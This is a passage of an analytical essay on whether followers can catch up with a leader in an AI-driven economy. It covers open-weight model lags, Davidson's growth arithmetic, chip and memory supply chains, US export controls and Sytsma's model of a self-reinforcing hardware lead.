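| Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | Several | About 7 |
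| Epoch AI, hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

For the first row, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model on each day and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a generous rule. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher than the leader's, the lag would have been six months.

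The average difference in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had previously found an average lag of three months, using data from January 2023 to October 2025. It thinks the newer figure may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions. Leading companies also don't always release their most capable models, so Epoch can't always test them.

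AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks without human help. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it came out.

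AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them and nobody was defending the networks. It had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It is uncertain whether the gap will stay narrow. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI said its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

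Tests may not show how useful a model is for real work. Interconnects objects that Epoch's index and CAISI's evaluations give every model the same simple tools, whereas developers train their models to use more elaborate programming software. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about its release. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

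These lags are short considering how little computing power the followers have. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A latecomer with as many chips as the leader might trail by less. Ho still regards computing power as the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and he expects the gap between American and Chinese developers to stay about the same or widen over the next two or three years. He adds that leading companies can use their best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026 he thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years.

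### When larger economies grow faster

A delay of a few months matters little in an economy that takes thirty years to double. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what might happen if growth became much faster. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work people do, so an economy can invest its output in more AI and robots, which produce more output in turn. Davidson thinks the growth rate would then rise over time, though he notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.

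He calls this the Superexponential Growth Argument and illustrates it with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant that all countries share. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so it doubles whenever output doubles, and a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

Suppose one country starts with an output of 100 and another with 50, and k is 0.0003. They initially grow at 3% and 1.5% a year. The larger economy is 3.5 times the size of the smaller after 20 years, 11 times after 30 years and 101 times after 33 years. If both had grown at the same constant rate, the larger would still be twice the size. The equation predicts infinite output for the larger country a few months after year 33, so it can apply only until physical limits slow growth.

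This version of the argument assumes that the countries neither trade nor learn from each other. According to Romer, doubling the factories and workers only doubles output, so a larger economy can grow faster only if it has better ideas. If every idea reached both countries at once, both would benefit from their combined research. Each would grow at a rate of k(Y₁ + Y₂), where Y₁ and Y₂ are their outputs. The ratio of their outputs would stay at 2 to 1, so the smaller country would keep its share, as the strategy-stealing argument implies.

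Because other countries can trade with each other, an economy trying to grow alone should be compared with all of theirs combined. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries producing the other 75% could outgrow it if it stopped trading with them. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the United States would produce about 73% of world output. China would produce two-thirds if it grew by the same factor instead. The United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half.

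Cutting off trade would hurt a majority bloc, because no single country can make everything it needs, least of all advanced chips. In Davidson's illustration, a sudden break cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level, so each side's share of the total stays the same. He thinks a leader might accept such a loss if growth were fast enough to make it up within weeks, or might threaten a break to get better terms.

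The 50% threshold favours human-centred principals who start with 99% of everything, provided they trade with each other and exclude the growth maximiser. But the same arithmetic could divide them. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of this might keep the first bloc from forming, but Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold it together, as could a government if the bloc is a single country.

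### Will know-how still spread?

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from a leader to its followers. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods because they could adopt technology that others had already developed. Competitors can pick up clues from a company's announcements of its discoveries and take apart the robots it sells. Davidson also thinks spies and hackers are hard to stop. He thinks a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion, and he is less certain about this than about anything else in the essay.

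A government that tried to stop the technology from spreading would have to forbid its own companies from making many profitable sales. Davidson thinks this could happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AIs to run the economy, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Otherwise, he expects competition between companies to spread the technology regardless of what the government prefers.

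One reader of the essay replied that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If AI made a country's technology advance a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still take about as long as before to reverse-engineer a product, and their version would be obsolete by the time they finished. Once AIs did the research, no human employees would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The reader expected AIs to be much easier to keep from leaking than an entire industry of people, and a country further ahead in AI to be much harder to hack.

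Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline but thought they had probably never accounted for much of the diffusion. Selling products and publishing results seemed more important to him, and companies would have strong reasons to keep selling. AI labour is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in an existing German factory, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany too. If the American government banned such sales, American companies would lose a lot of revenue and perhaps lose customers to Chinese competitors.

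The reader accepted that companies would sell abroad but not that their customers would learn to copy what they bought. The reader and Davidson had different situations in mind. Davidson assumed that followers would own or rent powerful AI, and saw no reason for copying to speed up less than invention. The reader assumed that one country would have superhuman AI for months or years while everyone else lacked it, and conceded that diffusion might speed up almost a hundredfold if Germany, France and Brazil also had such AI.

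Davidson conceded in return that if AI improved its own software very rapidly, a six-month lead would be a far greater advantage than any the United States has had over China in the past 70 years, and that copying might well be too slow. He thought followers could still catch up once software progress slowed, if most of the industrial growth was yet to come. The reader expected the software and industrial phases to overlap, so that the leader would already control more than half of the useful economy by the time software progress slowed.

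Renting an AI is also less useful to a latecomer if the AI obeys somebody else. Davidson asks whether American companies could instruct their AIs not to help foreign firms copy new technology. If they can, a human-centred principal who rents from a growth maximiser might get excellent help with other tasks but none with catching up. Competition between several sellers would make the restriction harder to maintain and might leave most of the profit with the German factory. A single seller could maintain the restriction and also charge monopoly prices.

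### What a four-month lag costs

The arithmetic is the same as in the race for sites where holdings double each year. If two economies follow the same path and one is L months behind, the leader is larger by a factor of

2^(L/D),

where D is the number of months in which output doubles. Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50% larger when both grow at 3% a year, which puts it about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

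A lag of four months in AI models need not put a whole economy four months behind, but suppose that it does:

| Output doubles every | Size of the leader's economy relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.008 |
| 1 year | 1.26 |
| 4 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 16 |

In each row, the follower copies everything four months late. Whether faster growth hurts it depends on whether copying speeds up too, which Davidson and his reader disagreed about. If copying speeds up as much as growth does, L shrinks along with D and the ratio stays the same. If the lag stays at four months because people still have to take products apart, or because the owner sells only old models, the ratio rises steeply.

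Strategy-stealing therefore requires more than non-rival knowledge. Latecomers must be able to obtain the knowledge even against its owner's wishes, and the delay must be short compared with the time an economy takes to double. Current lags of four to seven months easily meet the second condition at today's growth rates, but they would not if output doubled every month. Followers may not recover even after they obtain the knowledge, because the leader may have used the delay to acquire things that nobody can copy, from chip supplies to, as Davidson also suggests, the sun's energy.

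## Chips and the factories that make them

A copied model needs chips to run, and a chip running one owner's copy cannot run another's at the same time. Two owners of identical weights can therefore have very different capabilities. If one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies and get about ten times as much done.

### What ten times the chips can do

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match on tasks that AI could already do. It measured computing power in H100 equivalents. One equivalent is the power of a single H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for running models, enough for GPT-5 to generate about 19 trillion tokens a day.

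Converting tokens into workers was harder. A person thinks about 240,000 tokens per working day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a person's daily work, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

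Most of this uncertainty cancels out when two owners run the same model. A thief with GPT-5's weights and 48,000 H100 equivalents would have a tenth of OpenAI's digital workforce, whether OpenAI's numbered 400,000 or 300 million.

Chips also train models, and here a larger owner gains more than in proportion. Epoch AI writes the output of an AI system as

f(T, I) = constant × I × T^c,

where T is the computing power that goes into training the model, I is the computing power that goes into running it, and c measures how well extra training can replace extra running. Epoch puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's chips and both divide them between training and running in the same way. If each trains its own model and c is 1, the leader's output is 10 × 10 = 100 times the follower's. If the follower copies the leader's weights, T is the same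 for both and the ratio falls to 10.

Copying the weights therefore meets the condition for the strategy-stealing argument, because a follower with a tenth of the chips can now do a tenth of the work, though it still has to obtain those chips. The formula holds only over a limited range, since more training eventually stops helping.

No AI developer had close to a majority of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the world total in operation at about 16 million H100 equivalents. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives median estimates of 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more.

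Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chip owners do rent to competitors. SpaceX, for instance, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. A latecomer with money can therefore use chips without owning any, as long as the owners would rather rent them out than use them themselves.

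### From the lithography machine to the data centre

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A lithography machine uses light to print the circuit pattern on it, layer by layer, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The factory, or fab, etches and coats the wafer between exposures, then cuts it into separate processors. Advanced packaging joins a processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. The finished chips go into servers in a data centre.

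| Step | Rival | Non-rival but hard to copy | Main suppliers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines and the hours they run | The design of the light source and optics | ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines |
| Wafer processing | Wafer starts (the number of wafers a fab can begin each month) | How to make chips with few defects | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most advanced AI processors |
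| Advanced packaging | Time on the packaging line | How to join the parts without ruining any | TSMC has the largest share |
| High-bandwidth memory | Wafer starts and stacking capacity | How to stack and connect very thin memory chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States |
| Data centre | Space, cooling and electricity | How to run many thousands of chips as one system | The five cloud and internet companies with 71% of AI computing power |

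A shortage at any one step limits the whole chain. A follower with a perfect processor design and reserved manufacturing capacity at TSMC will still have no usable AI chips if it cannot buy memory.

The know-how in the third column is non-rival in Romer's sense, and chipmakers treat it that way. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes the "copy exactly" strategy that Intel and TSMC have long used. Each company works on one fab until a high proportion of its chips are good, then reproduces the same equipment and processing steps at its other fabs. Engineers copy everything, which suggests they can't always tell which details matter. An outsider who stole the written instructions would still need the same machines and a production line to practise on.

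Fabs with more orders also gain experience faster, because their engineers learn by processing wafers. This advantage resembles that of owning a port or power station that helps its owner claim further sites, except that a competitor's engineers can eventually learn the same things on their own production line.

Different products also compete for the same wafers. TuttoTech's *La carenza di memorie DRAM peggiorerà secondo Micron* (2026) explains that memory for AI servers needs more and larger chips than ordinary DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Server memory therefore takes up more wafer area and leaves less capacity for everything else.

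### Output sold before it exists

Buyers claim chips before a fab produces them. TuttoTech reports that by November 2026, Micron had sold 75% of the DRAM it expected to make in 2027 and was starting to negotiate sales for 2028. It had signed 26 multi-year agreements with customers, worth $32 billion in cash prepayments and financial commitments. Many of these agreements run for five years and include take-or-pay clauses, which require the customer to pay for the agreed volume even if it doesn't take delivery.

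The other two large memory makers have done the same. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reports that Samsung was moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts.

Contracts for future output make buyers compete for a rival good before it is made. Suppose a fab will make 100 units of memory next year and a growth maximiser has already signed for 75. A human-centred principal that arrives later with the same amount of money can get at most 25, unless the growth maximiser agrees to resell.

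Price alone is clearly not deciding who gets memory, so the latecomer cannot count on outbidding others for what remains, as it could in an ordinary market. Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* (2026) reports that the contract price of a standard 16-gigabit memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Yet the head of Micron's Japanese branch said that buyers were getting only about half of what they asked for, and the head of TeamGroup, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, expected some customers to be unable to find supplies in 2027 even at a high price. The figure of one half may overstate the shortage, because buyers who expect a supplier to cut their orders have a reason to ask for more than they need.

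The sellers are earning economic rent, which is income from owning something scarce beyond what it takes to keep it in use. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about 80%. Some of that profit is a return on skill and past investment, but a fivefold rise in price within a year is due more to scarcity. The money goes to fab owners, so a latecomer that overpays for memory doesn't enrich its competitor unless the competitor owns the fab.

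Take-or-pay contracts also make caution more expensive. A human-centred principal may want the option to stop for a year if its AI behaves worryingly, but under such a contract it would still have to pay for that year's memory. A growth maximiser does not plan to stop, so the clause costs it nothing unless demand collapses. The human-centred principal could avoid the clause by buying memory only as it needs it, but it would then be last in the queue during a shortage.

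### How long it takes to build more

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, collected estimates of construction times for a model of competition between two economies in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). They range from 2.5 to 6.5 years for a fab and from 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. An older study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found a shorter time for fabs, an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production across about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*. That average leaves out planning and permits, and most of those fabs were simpler than today's. One of the slower projects is a $13 billion SK Hynix plant that will not begin operating until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká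 výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

These delays are several times longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. A follower that could download a competitive model might still wait years for a new fab to make the chips to run it. If output doubled every year, a delay of 2.5 years would leave the leader with 5.7 times the follower's output, and a delay of 6.5 years with about 90 times.

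Those ratios are an upper limit for most followers, because they assume that the follower's whole economy waits for the fab. In practice it could rent chips or buy them from existing factories. An economy that doubled every year would probably also build fabs faster, since it would have robots and AI engineers. Still, a fab needs machines from other factories, which need parts from still others, and the slowest of these could delay the rest.

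### Withholding chips from a competitor

A government can stop a shipment of chips, but it can't recall a training method once someone has published it. American export controls deliberately use this difference, mainly against China, and the conditions for exemptions sometimes reflect it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses such exports, relaxed its policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China, including Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, lists among the conditions a certificate that there is sufficient supply in the United States, a requirement that would be unnecessary for a program because it can be copied.

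For years Chinese companies got around the controls by renting access to chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that they could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became some of the largest importers of such chips. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026) cites an October forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2026 Southeast Asia would host roughly three-quarters of the computing power that China uses abroad for AI.

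BIS (2026) acted against this in November with a rule on remote access. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs US permission to use covered chips if it gives more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country on the US list. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 chips, which is 0.04% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The rule lets the United States keep some control over chips after selling them, because it can apply to chips that a foreign data centre has already installed if the data centre starts serving such customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

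The first effects came within days. The Thaiger reports that Nvidia told server makers not to deliver orders to the four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply. According to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia*, bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit to Aolani, a Singapore company that had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

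How much this will slow Chinese AI is uncertain. Earlier controls did not prevent Chinese open-weight models from coming within months of the American frontier, but their developers could rent chips abroad and learn from American models' answers. The new rule restricts renting, so the earlier record may understate its effect. Smuggling weakens the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026) mentions a suspected scheme that took $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. The controls will probably reduce how many model copies and experiments Chinese companies can run more than they reduce the quality of the companies' best model, since the companies can still copy much of what determines quality.

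China's other answer is to make its own chips. Introl's *Jensen Huang's warning*, a blog post by a company that installs data-centre equipment, says that Huawei's AI chips are generations behind Nvidia's best but good enough for many uses. It also quotes Huang, then head of Nvidia, warning against the belief that China can't manufacture. Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China and had reason to argue that controls would only create a competitor, so neither Nvidia nor Introl is impartial. Lithography is probably the hardest step to replace. ASML is not allowed to sell its EUV machines to China, and Chinese fabs print fine patterns by exposing a wafer repeatedly on older machines, which takes more machine time per chip. The controls also close off foreign fabs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule makes it harder for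 foreign manufacturers to show that chips they produce for unapproved designers fall outside the restrictions.

Controls of this kind work because a few companies in a few friendly countries dominate most steps of the chain. Human-centred principals who held a majority of resources could use the same method against a growth maximiser, which fits Christiano's remark that a large majority can prevent a minority from doing harm. They would need the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States on their side. A growth maximiser that controlled one of those steps could restrict their access to chips in the same way, and many of them would have few alternatives. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than a single cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

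### More factories

A fab is a rival good, but unlike a harbour or a dam site, it can be reproduced given time, money and equipment, and high prices give companies a reason to build more. SK Hynix planned to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity in 2026, a third more than the year before. The length of the memory shortage is therefore a rough test of how long an early claim on chip supply can shut others out.

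| Forecaster | Forecast in the second half of 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Worse in 2027 than in 2026, lasting through 2028 | Chen |
| SK Hynix | Demand above supply until 2030 | Ganglani |
| Micron | Worse in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 | TuttoTech |
| Head of TeamGroup | Worst until mid-2027, balance in late 2028 at the earliest | Sözcü |
| TrendForce, a research firm | Prices stable from mid to late 2027, falling in 2028 | Tom's Hardware |

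The three gloomiest forecasts come from companies that sell memory. *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (Roach, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's chief executive made his prediction on the day the company's shares began trading in New York, when a long shortage was good news for investors. The chairman of Acer, which buys memory for its computers, has accused manufacturers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, though he has a financial interest too.

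TrendForce expects the memory shortage to ease because high prices have already reduced demand for consumer electronics, and the fabs that manufacturers began building in response to the shortage should open by 2028. In July 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that a rally in memory shares had stalled as investors wondered whether the new capacity would lead to oversupply. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak.

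If TrendForce is right, a buyer that missed out in 2026 can expect to find chips much easier to buy within two years, and even on SK Hynix's forecast the wait would be only about four years. A surplus would hurt buyers who committed early, since take-or-pay contracts would still oblige them to pay for volumes that latecomers could buy for less. But new fabs will end the shortage only if demand stops growing faster than supply. Supply might stay tight for much longer if the AI industry could use every additional chip profitably.

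### Why a lead in chips needs renewing

Chips also lose value quickly, partly because they wear out but mostly because better ones replace them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the new B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%. Sytsma cites depreciation schedules in which buildings lose 2 to 4% of their value a year and equipment loses 12 to 20%, and he notes that AI hardware may lose value even faster. Chips are also the largest cost of data centres. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that semiconductors account for 54 cents of every dollar the United States spends on data centres.

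Rapid growth in supply shrinks an old lead even further in relative terms. OpenAI used about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 1.74 million two years later, roughly 17 times as many. A competitor that had no chips at the end of 2023 but matched all of OpenAI's later additions would have had about 1.64 million by the end of 2025, or 94% of OpenAI's total.

Sytsma's model assumes that a gap in hardware capacity closes by 10 to 37% a year if nothing else affects it, so it would halve in roughly two to seven years. He inferred those rates from construction times, and they apply when followers are free to invest and build, not when export controls or exclusive contracts keep them out of the market.

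Because chips have to be replaced, a principal that starts late can nearly catch up with a rival, but only if it spends as much on chips. Suppose chips lose 20% of their value each year. A growth maximiser already has chips worth 100 and buys 20 more each year, just enough to stay at 100. A human-centred principal starts with none and also buys 20 a year. Its stock is worth 67 after five years and 89 after ten, and keeps approaching 100. If it buys only 15 a year because it spends the rest of its budget on welfare, its stock levels off at 75. A growth maximiser that put its extra income from AI into more chips each year would pull further ahead.

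## A model of hardware as a lasting lead

In February 2026 Sytsma published a model of a leading economy that reinvests its extra income in hardware. Knowledge spreads from the leader to a follower, but each economy has to build its own hardware, and a richer economy can build more. The leader's advantage either shrinks or keeps growing, depending on how fast knowledge spreads and how fast hardware accumulates.

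Sytsma calls the second outcome a decisive economic advantage, meaning that the lead reinforces itself and the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter. The term refers only to income, and he leaves open whether a much richer economy could also dominate politically or militarily.

The model assumes that both economies have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do any work a person can do. It also assumes that this AI reliably does what its operators want, so the model suits a contest between principals whose AIs obey them.

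### Three gaps

The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in three respects:

- technology (x), meaning how much a given amount of labour produces, whether people or AIs supply it;
- deployment (z), meaning how much AI labour the economy is trying to use;
- hardware (h), meaning the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means they are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Leaving out the temporary boost that a head start gives the leader, the equations are

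dx/dt = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = λz·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = λh·h + μ·y,

where dx/dt is the yearly change in x, and y is the gap in income per person.

In the first equation, λx is negative if the follower's copying closes the technology gap. A value of −0.2 means that copying removes about 20% of the gap a year. The second term represents learning by doing. An economy that runs more AI gains data and experience, which improve its technology at a rate β. This term uses the smaller of z and h because AI produces data and experience only when it has chips to run on.

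In the second equation, better technology leads an economy to use more AI (ρ), and the follower gradually adopts AI too (λz). If the leader tries to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage slows it down (τ).

In the third equation, the hardware gap closes at a rate λh as the follower builds, but the leader's higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

λx can also be positive. The leader's AI would then improve the next generation of AI faster than the follower could copy it, a process often called an intelligence explosion.

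### When chips are the limit

Income depends on capital (machines and buildings) as well as on technology and labour. Sytsma gives capital a weight of 0.3, so

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z),

where k is the gap in capital per person. In his fast-capital case, investors quickly supply each economy with as much capital as its productivity justifies. If capital costs the same in both economies, k equals x + z, and therefore y does too.

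Now suppose hardware is the limit. The leader can run only as much AI as it has chips for, so h replaces z in the first equation and in income, which becomes y = x + h. Putting this into the third equation gives

dx/dt = λx·x + β·h

dh/dt = μ·x + (λh + μ)·h.

To see whether the lead grows, suppose knowledge does spread (λx is negative) and hold the hardware gap still for a moment. The technology gap then settles where copying removes as much as learning adds, at x = βh/(−λx). With that value of x, the second equation becomes

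dh/dt = [βμ/(−λx) + λh + μ]·h.

The hardware gap grows if the bracket is positive, and multiplying by −λx turns this into a condition on the four rates:

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

The left side is the strength of the leader's loop, in which income buys hardware and running the hardware improves technology. The right side multiplies the speed of copying by the speed at which the hardware gap would close once the leader's reinvestment has offset part of the follower's building. Sytsma gets the same condition from matrix algebra without holding anything still. He also requires λx + λh + μ to be negative for a lead to fade, which is true in each of these illustrative cases of his:

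| Case | λx | λh | β | μ | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Grows |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.015 | Fades |
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Fades |

Suppose the leader in the flywheel case starts with gaps of 0.5 in technology and hardware, which puts it 65% ahead in each. Copying removes 0.10 a year from the technology gap, but learning adds 0.45. The hardware gap doesn't change at first, because the leader's extra income adds 0.10 a year and the follower's building removes 0.10. As the technology gap widens, the leader's income advantage rises and the hardware gap starts to grow too.

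Sytsma doesn't give growth rates for these cases, but they can be calculated from the equations. In the flywheel case, the income gap eventually grows by about 15% a year, doubling every four and a half years. Because the gap is the logarithm of the income ratio, each doubling squares that ratio, so a leader that is twice as rich becomes four times as rich and then sixteen times. In the scaling-wall case, the gap halves in about three years. In the stable-gap case, the follower eventually catches up, but the gap takes about 32 years to halve, so a leader that was four times as rich would still be twice as rich a generation later.

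### How fast would copying have to be?

The strategy-stealing argument relies on copying, so it matters how much faster copying would have to be to rescue the follower. Sytsma does not calculate this for the flywheel case, but it follows from his inequality. With the other values unchanged, copying would have to remove the technology gap at a rate above 0.9 a year, which means halving it in less than about nine months. The flywheel case assumes a half-life of three and a half years, and even the fastest copying in his simulations has a half-life of 2.3 years.

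Other researchers assume much faster copying. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading and a following country in AI research, and assumes that the spread of knowledge closes 10.6% of the capability gap every month, a half-life of about six and a half months. Copying at that speed would make the flywheel's lead fade, but slowly. The income gap would still take about 25 years to halve, because the leader would keep spending its higher income on hardware.

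Nobody has measured the rate that Gan uses. He chose it to match two judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which thinks that the follower is about six months behind and that it would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped completely. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which is consistent with the first judgement. But both judgements concern AI capability, whereas x in Sytsma's model covers all of an economy's technology. Methods for running a chip factory probably spread more slowly than methods for training a model.

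Faster copying may not be enough. If μ is at least as large as the rate at which the hardware gap closes, the right side of the inequality is zero or negative, and the lead grows however quickly the follower copies. This holds only while hardware is the limit. Nearly instant copying might remove that limit, since a leader with no better technology has less reason to run more AI than the follower does. Sytsma's simulations stop at the edge of this case, because his highest μ is 0.1 and his slowest rate of closing is about the same. He compares a μ of 0.1 to spending 10% of national income on AI infrastructure. His lowest μ, 0.003, reflects today's spending of a few tenths of a per cent of world income.

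A shortage of chips still slows the leader in these two examples, although Sytsma describes scarce hardware as a possible moat, a barrier that protects the leader. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if βρ > λx·λz. In the stable-gap case, Sytsma sets ρ at 0.4 and λz at −0.15, which gives 0.08 against 0.0225. That leader would pull away if it had all the chips it wanted, and its lead fades only because they are scarce. In the flywheel case, the income gap grows by 15% a year when chips are scarce and would grow by about 70% if they were plentiful.

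In the model, both economies also save the same share of income, which leaves out a human-centred principal's spending on welfare. One way to add this is to let the growth maximiser's hardware grow slightly faster every year, beyond what its higher income pays for. In the stable-gap case, with one extra percentage point a year, the income gap would settle at 0.7 instead of closing, leaving the growth maximiser permanently twice as rich. The original head start would have worn off by then, so the whole advantage would come from the difference in spending.

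### 4,000 simulated contests

Nobody knows the right values for the rates, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, with each run covering 20 years. He tested head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast capital and with slow capital, which an economy builds up gradually from savings. Each of the eight combinations had 500 runs. During the head start, the leader gains up to 1 a year in each gap from advantages the model doesn't explain, such as better organisation or friendlier regulation. At the maximum, a two-year head start produces a gap of 2, or a ratio of about seven to one.

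He then counted the runs in which the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower. To reach that ratio from equality in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If it then invested a tenth of its income in hardware each year, that would be ten times the follower's entire annual income.

| Head start | Lead fades, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Lead fades, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
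|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

The lead fades in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start is. A longer head start makes a growing lead reach a hundredfold sooner, but it doesn't turn a fading lead into a growing one. In a race for ten unclaimed sites, by contrast, a two-year head start fixes the shares permanently. Slow capital also mainly affects the timing, and the inequality for the fast-capital case still guarantees a growing lead. In the remaining runs, the lead grows without reaching a hundredfold, and the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

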